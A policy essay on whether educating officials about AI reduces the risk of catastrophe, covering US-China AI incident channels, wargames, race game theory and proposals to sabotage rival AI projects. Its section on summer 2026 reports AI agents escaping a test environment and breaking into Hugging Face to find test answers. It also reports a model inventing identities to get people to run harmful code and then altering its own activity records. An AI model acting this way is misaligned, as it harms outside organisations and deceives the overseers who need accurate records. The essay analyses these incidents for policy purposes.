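Something similar has already happened between friendly countries. Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect an attack. Xinhua, China's state news agency, was also fairly calm about the summer's break-ins. Its *News Analysis* (2026) attributed them to technical errors and raised the suspicion that the companies were advertising their models. But none of the incidents it described had affected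 Chinese systems, so this is weak evidence of how Beijing would react to one that did.

Officials who know that accidents happen have a second explanation to consider, but they can't tell from that alone which one is true. Horowitz points out that it's hard to convince anyone that a software failure was an accident, and that outsiders can't see how much autonomy a system has. A government that had attacked deliberately could also claim that its AI had malfunctioned. The accused country would need to send evidence quickly, such as records of what the agent did, to someone who can interpret it.

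The United States and China made some progress towards this in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Horowitz takes the agreement as a sign that even rivals share an interest in avoiding accidental war. But it was easy to make, because both governments already wanted to keep that control and neither gained a way to check whether the other was complying.

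At their summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a "communication channel" for incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The weekend before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed an incident notification system to China's vice premier, He Lifeng, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Bessent was reportedly one of the most worried people in the administration, so it looks like a worried official had enough authority to act. But nobody has reported what made him worried, and by then the summer's incidents were widely known from the press.

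The two governments had not explained what counted as an incident, how the channel would work or who would run it. They also used different names for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House text that refers to "SI incidents", for super intelligence, and a Chinese government text that refers to "AI incidents". VietNamNet reports that Trump said the two leaders had spent little time on AI, and most of that on the new name.

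The definition will determine what each side hears about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that had entered the Chinese grid but not yet switched anything off would meet Triolo's test but might fail Chan's, even though a warning would be most useful at that stage.

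Triolo also thinks each country would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. Otherwise Washington may not know about an agent and so couldn't warn Beijing about it. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks, and says that news of anything affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the Chinese account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military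 AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human involvement is enough. For example, an officer who approves a list of 400 targets in a minute is involved, but probably less than most people would want.

Older agreements suggest that such measures can help a little. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement under which the American and Soviet navies shared information to prevent misunderstandings at sea. He thinks that agreement mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. But a communication channel doesn't help if one side refuses to use it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China refused. A channel between technical staff might be more likely to stay open during a dispute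 than one between ministers, because answering it would look less like a political concession.

### What games can show

Researchers use wargames to study how officials might behave in an AI crisis. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame about a future conflict in Asia in which autonomous weapons were common. The speed of those weapons led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. The players had chosen how much autonomy to give the weapons, sometimes to show resolve, and the weapons then acted before anyone could reconsider.

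The game Intelligence Rising covers a longer period. Players act as governments and AI companies racing to build more powerful systems. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on 43 games over four years. It reports that racing was destabilising and that good outcomes usually required cooperation between teams with strong reasons to compete. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. These findings are based on the experience of the people who ran the games, who also designed the world the players were reacting to.

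*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, put 214 national security experts into teams to handle a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then gave the same crisis to language models. The people and the models made broadly similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and the team discussions they simulated had strangely little disagreement. An official who asks a chatbot for advice in a crisis should know about both tendencies, although newer models may behave differently.

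Games are good at revealing missing plans. In the Institute for Security and Technology's exercise, for example, government and industry each waited for the other to act, which would be a problem in a real emergency. But a few dozen games can't show how often a crisis would end in war. Players also know that nobody will die, and many of them will never hold the jobs they are playing.

Researchers can also use a game to test cause and effect by randomly assigning groups to different versions of it. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg had some groups of security professionals respond to the loss of a drone and others to the loss of a crewed aircraft. The groups that lost a drone escalated less. None of these four studies tested whether teams that had learned how AI fails handled a crisis better than teams that hadn't, so they provide little evidence about the value of a course.

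### The summer of 2026

In July and August 2026, three American companies disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. The OpenAI case is the best documented. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models found ways to exchange messages and get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for answers to the test. The dates in this table come mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from Otto (2026), in *OpenAI*.

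| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but OpenAI let the run continue |
| 4–7 July | An internal service failed; OpenAI investigated, made repairs and resumed its tests |
| 11–12 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
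| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detected the agents' activity and connected it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public |
| 23 July | US and European officials confirmed that they knew |

American officials responded quickly once they heard about the incident. By 23 July, Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*. Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act the same week. The Straits Times' *White House monitors OpenAI’s ‘rogue’ AI incident* reports that the act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that put lives or the economy at risk. Senator Mark Warner,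 who had already proposed that the NSA test the most powerful models before release, spoke to OpenAI's staff.

European officials heard slightly earlier. According to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia*, they said that both OpenAI and Anthropic, which disclosed three break-ins of its own at the end of July, had informed them before telling the public. They then moved slowly. The European Commission gained new powers over AI companies on 2 August, but it was still investigating in mid-October, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). By then it had asked both companies for detailed information. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that it was unclear whether the EU's AI Act applied, because the law generally exempts testing before a model goes on sale. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026)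 argues that the Act required companies to report the Hugging Face case but may not require them to report future ones.

American states and senators responded mostly with letters. Fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details in August, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. In October, Senators Cantwell and Rounds urged the administration to require safety standards and independent testing, including of whether models try to escape their test environments (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

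These responses provide little evidence of how well officials would handle a runaway AI system, because the break-in was over before any of them is known to have heard of it. About eight weeks passed between the first warning signs and OpenAI's public disclosure. Expertise in machine learning would not have helped a minister respond any sooner. In this kind of crisis, whether officials get the information seems to matter more than how well they understand it.

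People also disagree about whether this was a loss of control. Jeffrey Ladish, whose organisation Palisade Research tests AI models, said the models knew OpenAI didn't want them to hack another company and "did it anyway" (Khaleej Times, *Has AI become too powerful?*, 2026). Andrew Soltan, an Oxford researcher quoted by Xinhua, replied in effect that someone had deliberately turned the safeguards off. Both accounts can be true. The models acted outside their developers' direction, but OpenAI could stop them once it noticed. A more capable system might be harder to stop, and officials would then face decisions that nobody had to make in July.

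The UK government's AI Security Institute itself found some of this behaviour. It tested seven models with internet access and fewer safeguards, and recorded 19 actions that clearly went beyond the limits of the tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17. In the worst case, a model invented several identities to persuade real people to run harmful code, then altered its own activity records when someone challenged it, according to VTC News' *AI của Anthropic và OpenAI giả mạo danh tính*. The institute found no evidence of real harm. Its expertise allowed the British government to learn about the problem directly instead of waiting for a company to disclose it, but did not prevent the models from contacting strangers during testing.

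### Preparing for an AI emergency

Two years before these incidents, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) described a fictional company whose AI system speeds up AI research until nobody can control it. Some employees are worried, but they don't know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Security officials know about the danger in theory but give it low priority because they are busy with China and AI weapons. The paper's ten proposals include a hotline with trained staff, inspectors based inside AI companies, a government emergency unit, written plans and regular drills.

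In the OpenAI case, a hotline might not have helped in May, because the team that saw the messages would have had to realise that they were important enough to report. OpenAI says the managers who dealt with the July failure didn't know that the agents had built a message board. An inspector with access to the monitoring alerts would have had a better chance of helping, since an alert came on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. But an inspector who sees hundreds of alerts a week could easily miss an important one.

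The most promising proposal is to agree in advance on triggers, events that automatically start a response. A rule could require a company to pause a test whenever a model gets online without permission, and to call the government if it can't explain why within a day. That rule would have applied in late May. It would cause some unnecessary pauses, but losing a few days of testing is minor compared with a serious break-in. OpenAI has since adopted something similar. Its systems will alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and pause the work if nobody resolves it.

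A kill switch is of limited use if nobody knows which system to switch off. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI hadn't yet linked it to its own models, so Homeland Security wouldn't have known which company to give orders to, or what to order. The proposed power would be more useful in a longer emergency, particularly if a company refused to shut down a profitable model. It wouldn't work on copies that someone had already stolen.

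The government would need people to carry out a response to an AI crisis. Practitioners surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology complained that no mechanism exists to act on a warning sign. The White House has since set up an AI task force, but it does not include CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency that works with the companies that run power grids and water systems. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the task force could struggle to work with those companies as a result. If an AI agent got into a water system, the operator might call CISA, which would have to find out who on the task force was in charge.

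### Whether learning survives the pressure

Even well-taught officials may fail to apply what they know in a real crisis. Horowitz notes that speed pushes people towards quick, intuitive judgements, and the crew of the USS Vincennes misread an airliner's altitude even though it was on their screens. Hierarchy makes this worse because a junior officer who doubts an alarm has to contradict a superior. OpenAI's experience suggests that people can fail to apply their knowledge even when they have more than minutes to decide. Its staff understood AI about as well as anyone, but the company still let a suspicious run continue.

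The usual way to prepare for a crisis is to think it through beforehand and put the result into a procedure. This worked in November 1979, when American warning computers showed a huge Soviet missile attack. Officers followed the routine of checking the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and concluded within minutes that the alarm was false. Someone had fed a training exercise into the live system. The officers didn't need to work out how the computer had failed, because the people who wrote the routine had assumed that it could. The NSA had a similar advantage in the encryption episode, since replacement standards already existed.

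But a procedure can also be based on a misunderstanding. Petrov told the BBC that his instructions were to rely on the computer's readings, and he had to disregard those instructions to get the right answer. The Patriot crews who put their launchers on standby were following a new safeguard when they shot down an American plane. Procedures work best for failures that someone has foreseen, and an AI system may fail in unexpected ways.

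Drills can find some of these mistakes, but people can also mistake a drill for a real attack. In January 2018, during a drill, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency believed that a missile attack was real and sent a warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. It had practised sending warnings but not retracting them, and the Federal Communications Commission found that it hadn't planned for a false alarm. Its staff had to work out how to cancel the warning while people were hiding in storm drains.

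This makes the people who write plans for AI emergencies the most important to teach, because they have months to think and their plans apply to whoever is on duty. The plans should cover how to cancel an alarm as well as how to raise one, and should give junior officers a way to report a doubt without asking permission. Watch officers still need to practise with failures they haven't seen before. A president probably needs to know much less, mainly that an AI accident is possible and which expert to call before assuming an incident is an attack.

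## How better understanding could raise the risk

Teaching officials about AI could fail to reduce the risk of catastrophe, or even increase it. An official who learns how powerful AI may become might rush to build it before a rival does, or order an attack on a foreign data centre in response to a threat that doesn't exist.

In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) is unsure whether leaders ought to know what is coming, though most people who work on AI policy would say they obviously should. He had read a RAND study which suggests that leaders are most likely to attack a rival preventively if they believe advanced AI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage. An official who had never learned about AI probably wouldn't hold either belief.

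### Getting there before a rival

A country can make itself less safe by trying to protect itself. It buys weapons for defence, a rival that can't tell what they are for buys more of its own, and both end up poorer and more frightened. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that it is especially hard to avoid when nobody can tell defensive abilities from offensive ones. AI makes them particularly hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in hospital software for the people who repair them can find the same flaws for an attacker, and satellite images of a data centre don't show whether it is used for defence or attack.

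The most famous warning of this kind is the letter Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt in 1939. The physicist Leo Szilard drafted it because he feared that Germany would use a chain reaction in uranium to build a bomb, and Einstein, who was far better known, signed it. Einstein told Roosevelt that "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" were conceivable and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He asked Roosevelt to keep in touch with the physicists and help them speed up their experiments, but he didn't explicitly ask for a weapon.

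Roosevelt set up a committee, which at first gave the physicists just $6,000. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, began in 1942, after British scientists had calculated that a bomb would need far less uranium than most physicists had assumed. The letter therefore deserves less credit, or blame, than it usually gets, but it did bring the subject to Roosevelt's attention two years before the United States entered the war.

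Germany never came close to building a bomb. In 1942 its army gave up on having one in time for the war, but the Allies didn't find this out until late 1944. By then the Manhattan Project employed over 100,000 people, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because there was no German bomb to race against. Szilard spent July 1945 collecting signatures asking the United States not to use the bomb on Japan before offering it terms of surrender. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

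Szilard was right about the physics and the president listened, so the briefing was a success by most standards. But neither man knew how the German work was going. Experts who warn officials about a technology usually know much more about what it can do than about what a foreign government is doing with it. The outcome doesn't prove the warning was a mistake, because a German bomb was a reasonable fear in 1939 and ignoring a real one would have been disastrous.

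American officials now hear similar warnings about China and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. In March 2025, RAND's Jim Mitre told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might give whoever got it first a "decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). In a September 2026 radio conversation, *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?*, Kelly and Feng describe the same reasoning in the White House, where the president's case for speed is that China will otherwise build the technology first.

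Emily Feng, a former China correspondent, questions whether China is running that race. Its planning documents emphasise applying AI as fast as possible, and it has no obvious interest in a model that could turn on everybody. A panel convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also warned against calling the competition a simple or symmetric race, because China's "AI Plus" strategy focuses on spreading AI through existing industries. American officials may therefore be making Szilard's mistake about China. But Feng also says Chinese companies have almost caught up with American ones, and China's government could change its plans, so a course that played down China's ambitions could mislead officials in the opposite direction.

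### What winning is worth

The best reply to the argument about competition is that officials can also learn that a country may lose control of the AI it builds, and that winning isn't worth much if nobody ends up in control.

Abraham and colleagues' model shows when this second lesson would matter. Two countries each choose whether to develop AGI carefully or to race, which means spending less effort on safety. Only one develops it first, but the other still benefits somewhat because it can use the technology later. If either country races, both face extra danger, such as losing control of the system.

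The numbers are invented, but the rules come from the model. Finishing first is worth 10 and finishing second is worth 2. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one races, its chance rises to 75 percent. Suppose officials on both sides think the extra danger is small and count it as a loss of 1. A country that races alone can then expect 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − 1 = 7. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

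| Danger costs 1 | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States is careful | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| United States races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

The United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma. The United States gets more by racing whether China is careful (7 instead of 6) or races too (5 instead of 3), and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 5, although each would have got 6 if both had been careful.

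Now suppose officials in both countries learn that racing could easily lead to a loss of control, and they raise the cost to 4.

| Danger costs 4 | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States is careful | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China is careful, the United States now does better by being careful too. Neither country has a reason to break an agreement once both are keeping it. Racing alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.75 − 0.5) × (10 − 2) = 2, so officials are no longer tempted to race when they think the danger outweighs that gain.

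The second table still has a bad outcome in which both countries race, because each will race if it expects the other to. With these numbers, the United States should be careful only if it thinks the chance that China will be careful is above 2 divided by the harm a loss of control would do. That is 50 percent when the harm is 4, and 20 percent when it is 10. So the worse officials think a loss of control would be, the less they need to trust the other country. But they still need some trust, and there isn't much. Feng reports that when Anthropic's chief executive proposed that both countries slow down, many people in China saw it as a trick to hold them back while the United States got further ahead.

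The result also depends on both governments learning the lesson. If only American officials raise their estimate of the cost to 4, China still prefers to race whatever the United States does. American officials who realise this will still race, despite being more worried than before, because racing gives them a payoff of 2 and holding back gives them 0.

Officials also have to believe that haste causes the danger. If they think a careful project is just as likely to escape control, the loss of 4 applies to every cell and racing becomes the better choice again. A course that teaches only that AI is dangerous could therefore leave a country racing, unless its officials consider not building the system, an option the model leaves out.

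The model also assumes that a second racer adds no danger, which may make racing look better than it is. Under that assumption, a country loses nothing by joining a race its rival has started. If a second racer instead raised the harm from 4 to 7, a country whose rival was racing would get −1 by racing too and 0 by holding back. Holding back would then be better whatever the rival did.

The hardest problem for the reply is that officials may learn both lessons but take the first more seriously. An official who thinks second place means subjugation might value it at −50 instead of 2. Racing would then stay tempting until the penalty for danger exceeded 15. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry that racing pressure could lead officials to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. Such officials would be racing despite understanding the danger.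 Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, offers a less frightening picture of second place. On this view, countries also compete over many years to accumulate net benefits (the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption), and a country that manages risk well can come out ahead.

There is a little evidence that people reason along these lines. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants had to advise the president. They were told that China had begun a $200 billion effort to reach AGI within 12 months, then that an American company claimed to have reached it and wanted government support. Participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American work or obstructing China's. Those who emphasised safety were prepared to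 give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. The exercise didn't assign these beliefs at random, and people who fear AI may simply be more inclined to favour agreements. Still, the results are consistent with both the argument about competition and the reply to it.

### Pointing enemies to a weapon

Warnings meant for officials can also reach people who want to cause harm. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of al-Qaeda's leaders, wrote to its military chief about biological and chemical weapons, which he had been studying in Western books. He wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only because "the enemy drew our attention to them", since it kept worrying aloud about how easy they were to make. A journalist found the message on a computer he bought in Kabul after the American invasion.

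The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program* suggests that this enemy may have been William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the people there. A photograph of him with the bag reportedly turned up in Afghanistan.

The message isn't conclusive. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced al-Qaeda's interest to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The structure al-Qaeda adopted in the early 1990s also included a committee on weapons of mass destruction, and Harmouch (2026) describes such weapons as a longstanding ambition that Osama bin Laden called a religious duty. So American warnings probably didn't create the ambition, but they may have directed it towards biological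 weapons.

Al-Zawahiri then found that the warnings had exaggerated how easy the weapons were to make. His programme started with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist couldn't obtain a strain of anthrax that causes disease, and al-Zawahiri got rid of him in 2000. The next one had to abandon his laboratory when the Americans invaded. Al-Zawahiri had written that finding a specialist would be the fastest way to succeed, but he never found one who was good enough. An AI model that could do some of the specialist's work might have helped him a great deal, so publicity about AI and biological weapons could do more damage than Cohen's warning with the bag of sugar.

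Staying silent about a danger can also do harm, because hospitals can't prepare for something nobody mentions and because the silence can itself be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it.

Private briefings avoid most of this problem. A health official can learn which orders a DNA supplier should refuse without anyone saying publicly that a chatbot can help make a plague. But an official who needs money for defences has a good reason to repeat the most frightening detail in public afterwards. Before the meeting ends, briefers could agree with the official on a public version of the briefing that names the defences that need money and leaves out any claim about how easy an attack would be.

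### Who does the teaching

Many of the people who teach officials about AI also want something from them. Jensen Huang, who has flown with Trump to Beijing, favours faster AI development and runs Nvidia, which sells the chips for it. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Dan Hendrycks directs, has a campaign page for *Superintelligence Strategy*, where it writes that policymakers "must put this strategy into action". The paper is expert analysis, as the Center says, but other experts think the strategy could start a war. In the Pakistani workshops, officials became more or less willing to adopt AI depending on what their teachers emphasised.

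In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of using talk of an arms race and of existential risk to persuade governments to accept lower safety standards for military AI. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found the analysis of nuclear risk. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, which gave engineers a limit to test designs against. He also thought that experts in a democracy should measure a risk and leave others to decide whether to accept it.

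Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI developers have taken terms from safety engineering, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", and changed their meanings. An acquisition officer who learned these terms from a supplier could easily believe that a system had met a military safety standard when it had passed only the supplier's own tests.

Khlaaf and Myers West, however, call existential risks "speculative", a position that was easier to defend before models broke into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026. An official who heard only from them might learn a lot about unreliable software but too little about loss of control.

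Cancelling the courses wouldn't make officials neutral, because companies would still lobby them. It would be more useful to have two teachers who disagree and make each say what evidence would change their mind. Advocates can present opposing views. AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits and his centre funds, ran a long attack on his strategy. Even balanced teachers could leave officials with just enough knowledge to trust AI too much, as the experiment with aircraft pictures hinted. A short course should therefore probably spend most of its time on a few decisions that its students will face.

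### False alarms

Friedman's surveys found that security officials tend to overestimate the chance of whatever danger they are considering, and a dramatic briefing could make this worse. In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. By the end of 1961, satellite photographs had revealed only a handful. Partly because of the mistaken belief in a Soviet lead, both countries still went on to spend huge sums on missiles. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union took the rest of the decade to catch up.

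A real attack can also lead officials to the wrong conclusion. A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, killing five people. The letters included the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great". According to CTC Sentinel (2026), they shaped President Bush's view of the threat because they seemed to show that terrorists were now using weapons of mass destruction inside the United States. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a biological weapons researcher for the US government. By then the United States had invaded Iraq to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had. The letters were only one influence on the decision to invade.

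Secrecy makes these mistakes harder to correct, because fewer people can see the evidence and object to it. Suppose an intelligence report overstates China's progress towards AGI. Officials might respond by classifying American research on how to keep AI under control, which Chinese developers also need, and by moving money from testing models to building them. If the report is secret, academics who could have found the error won't be able to read it.

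But better understanding also ended the missile scare, when American analysts studied photographs and found that the missiles weren't there. Courses could prepare officials for false alarms by giving them old intelligence reports, some of them wrong, and asking what further evidence they would want before acting. An official who has learned to fear AI but not to check for false alarms is probably more dangerous than one who has learned neither.

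### The proposal to sabotage AI projects

The most dangerous response to a false alarm would be an attack. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think a preventive war over AGI is unlikely. They think a country would be more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of attack to create stability. They argue that no major power could tolerate a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly everything. A rival that kept control of the system could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger. Other governments would therefore sabotage the project, first by secretly spoiling the training of the model, then by open cyberattacks, and as a last resort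 by bombing the data centres. Because each government knows this, none should dare to try. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

The proposal is a useful test of whether understanding makes policy safer, because its proponents and critics all know a lot about AI or strategy. One attraction is that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds both up, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes. But if AI projects became very hard to hack, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

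In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that the threat isn't believable, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious moment to attack, because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and at different times in different fields. Each government would watch the other with near paranoia, and a misunderstanding could start a war.

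*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the critical article by Jason Ross Arnold that Hendrycks published in AI Frontiers, is about what spies can see. If China stockpiled advanced chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, American officials might mistakenly think it was close to superintelligence and sabotage it. They could also miss a real breakthrough, because better algorithms don't show up in satellite photographs. Senior American policymakers said they were surprised when China's DeepSeek released a good, cheap model in January 2025. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, similarly argues that this kind of enforcement requires a stage of AI progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt before it is too late.

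*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that these dangers come from the race itself. Governments would consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM, so it is better for them to discuss in advance what would provoke it. The paper suggests that no country should cross the line of letting AI systems design their successors without human involvement, and argues that this line needn't be exact. The United States, for example, has never specified which cyberattack would lead it to use nuclear weapons, and no country has tested where that threshold is.

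Hendrycks and Khoja are right that refusing to talk about sabotage wouldn't prevent it. But the line they draw at full autonomy would be difficult to observe, because AI already assists human researchers and an outsider would have to tell the two apart. They also expect that as security experts grasp what superintelligence could do, norms will shift and governments will find it easier to justify sabotage. They consider this shift helpful, but someone who feared the effects of teaching officials about AI would predict the same shift.

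Because of this disagreement, an official who had read all of this work would still not know whether to protect a new data centre. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its data centres so that nobody can destroy them in a first strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, because their system works only while each side can still stop the other.

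The strategists all think an unrestrained race is dangerous, and both Mazarr and Hendrycks want better intelligence about rivals' AI and more communication with them. Their main disagreement is partly about facts, especially how suddenly superintelligence would arrive and how much of a rival's progress anyone could see, and further study might bring them closer on those. But although they know a great deal about AI, they still disagree about whether to threaten an attack, the question that matters most for the risk of war.

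### What to teach, to whom and when

The riskiest lesson is that AI will be enormously powerful and that China is about to have it. Teachers could make this lesson safer by explaining in the same session how rushing can lead to losing control of AI, and by separating what is known about China's work from what American companies assume. Officials who might approve sabotage should also go through cases like the chip stockpile and say what else could explain the evidence. Details of how to misuse AI should go only to people who need them to build defences.

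If only one government learns the argument about loss of control, it may go on racing. Another course for American officials may do less good than a meeting where American and Chinese specialists examine the same test results and report back to their own leaders. Similar meetings helped before the ABM Treaty. A meeting on AI could give away useful technical knowledge, so the specialists would have to choose tests that show how models misbehave without showing how to build better ones.

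The best time to teach officials is while AGI still seems some way off. In a longer version of Abraham and colleagues' model, countries keep earning money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives, and each sticks to one pace throughout. Suppose careful development earns slightly more than racing in the meantime, perhaps because customers trust it. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each period, then with the first table's numbers, that extra income has to be at least 0.11 per period to outweigh the temptation to race. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to be at least 1, nine times as much. Officials who first hear about loss of control when AGI seems imminent will have much less reason to slow down, and they may already have promised voters that they will win the race.

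## How to test whether the link holds

Evaluators have to test the steps by which a course is meant to prevent catastrophes, because the most direct test, counting catastrophes in countries with and without trained officials, would take more than a thousand years.

### Why nobody can measure the final outcome

The number of observations a trial needs depends mostly on how large a difference it has to detect. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the formula for comparing two proportions. With the usual settings, it is:

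n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of observations in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are how often the measured outcome occurs without and with training. The 1.960 corresponds to 5 percent significance, meaning a useless course would appear to have an effect in one trial in 20. The 0.842 corresponds to 80 percent power, or an 80 percent chance of detecting the expected effect if it is real.

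Suppose untrained officials follow an AI system's wrong advice in 9 percent of trials and trained officials do so in 4 percent, roughly the gap between the public and the West Point cadets. Detecting that difference would take about 380 independent observations per group (n = 7.85 × (0.0819 + 0.0384) / 0.05²), which researchers could collect in a few weeks.

Suppose that training officials lowers a country's yearly risk of catastrophe from 1.0 to 0.9 percent, which would be a large effect for a course. The trial would then need n = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0089) / 0.001², or about 148,000 country-years per group. If half of the world's roughly 195 countries trained their officials and the other half didn't, that would take about 1,500 years. This is an underestimate, because the formula treats countries as independent, and a nuclear war or an escaped AI system would affect many of them at once.

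The historical record is much too short to show whether the link holds. There has been no nuclear war in the 81 years since 1945. By the rule used earlier for the intelligence agency's model, that record is consistent with a yearly risk anywhere from close to zero to 3.7 percent (3/81). If something had halved the risk in 1985, nobody could tell from the number of wars.

Evaluators could count near misses, which happen more often than catastrophes. But training may make people more willing to report them. If reports of false alarms doubled after a course, the warning system might have got worse, or officers might be reporting false alarms they would previously have kept quiet about.

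### The chain in numbers

A rough calculation can still show what to expect from a programme. All the percentages here are invented.

| Step | Share | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Officials take the course | – | 1,000 officials |
| They retain what they learned | 50% | 500 officials |
| They meet a relevant decision | 5% | 25 decisions |
| They decide differently because of the course | 10% | 2.5 decisions |
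| The change lasts | 50% | 1.25 decisions |

So training 1,000 people produces 1.25 lasting changes. If 70 percent of these changes lower the risk and 30 percent raise it by the same amount, the net effect is 1.25 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.5 risk-reducing changes.

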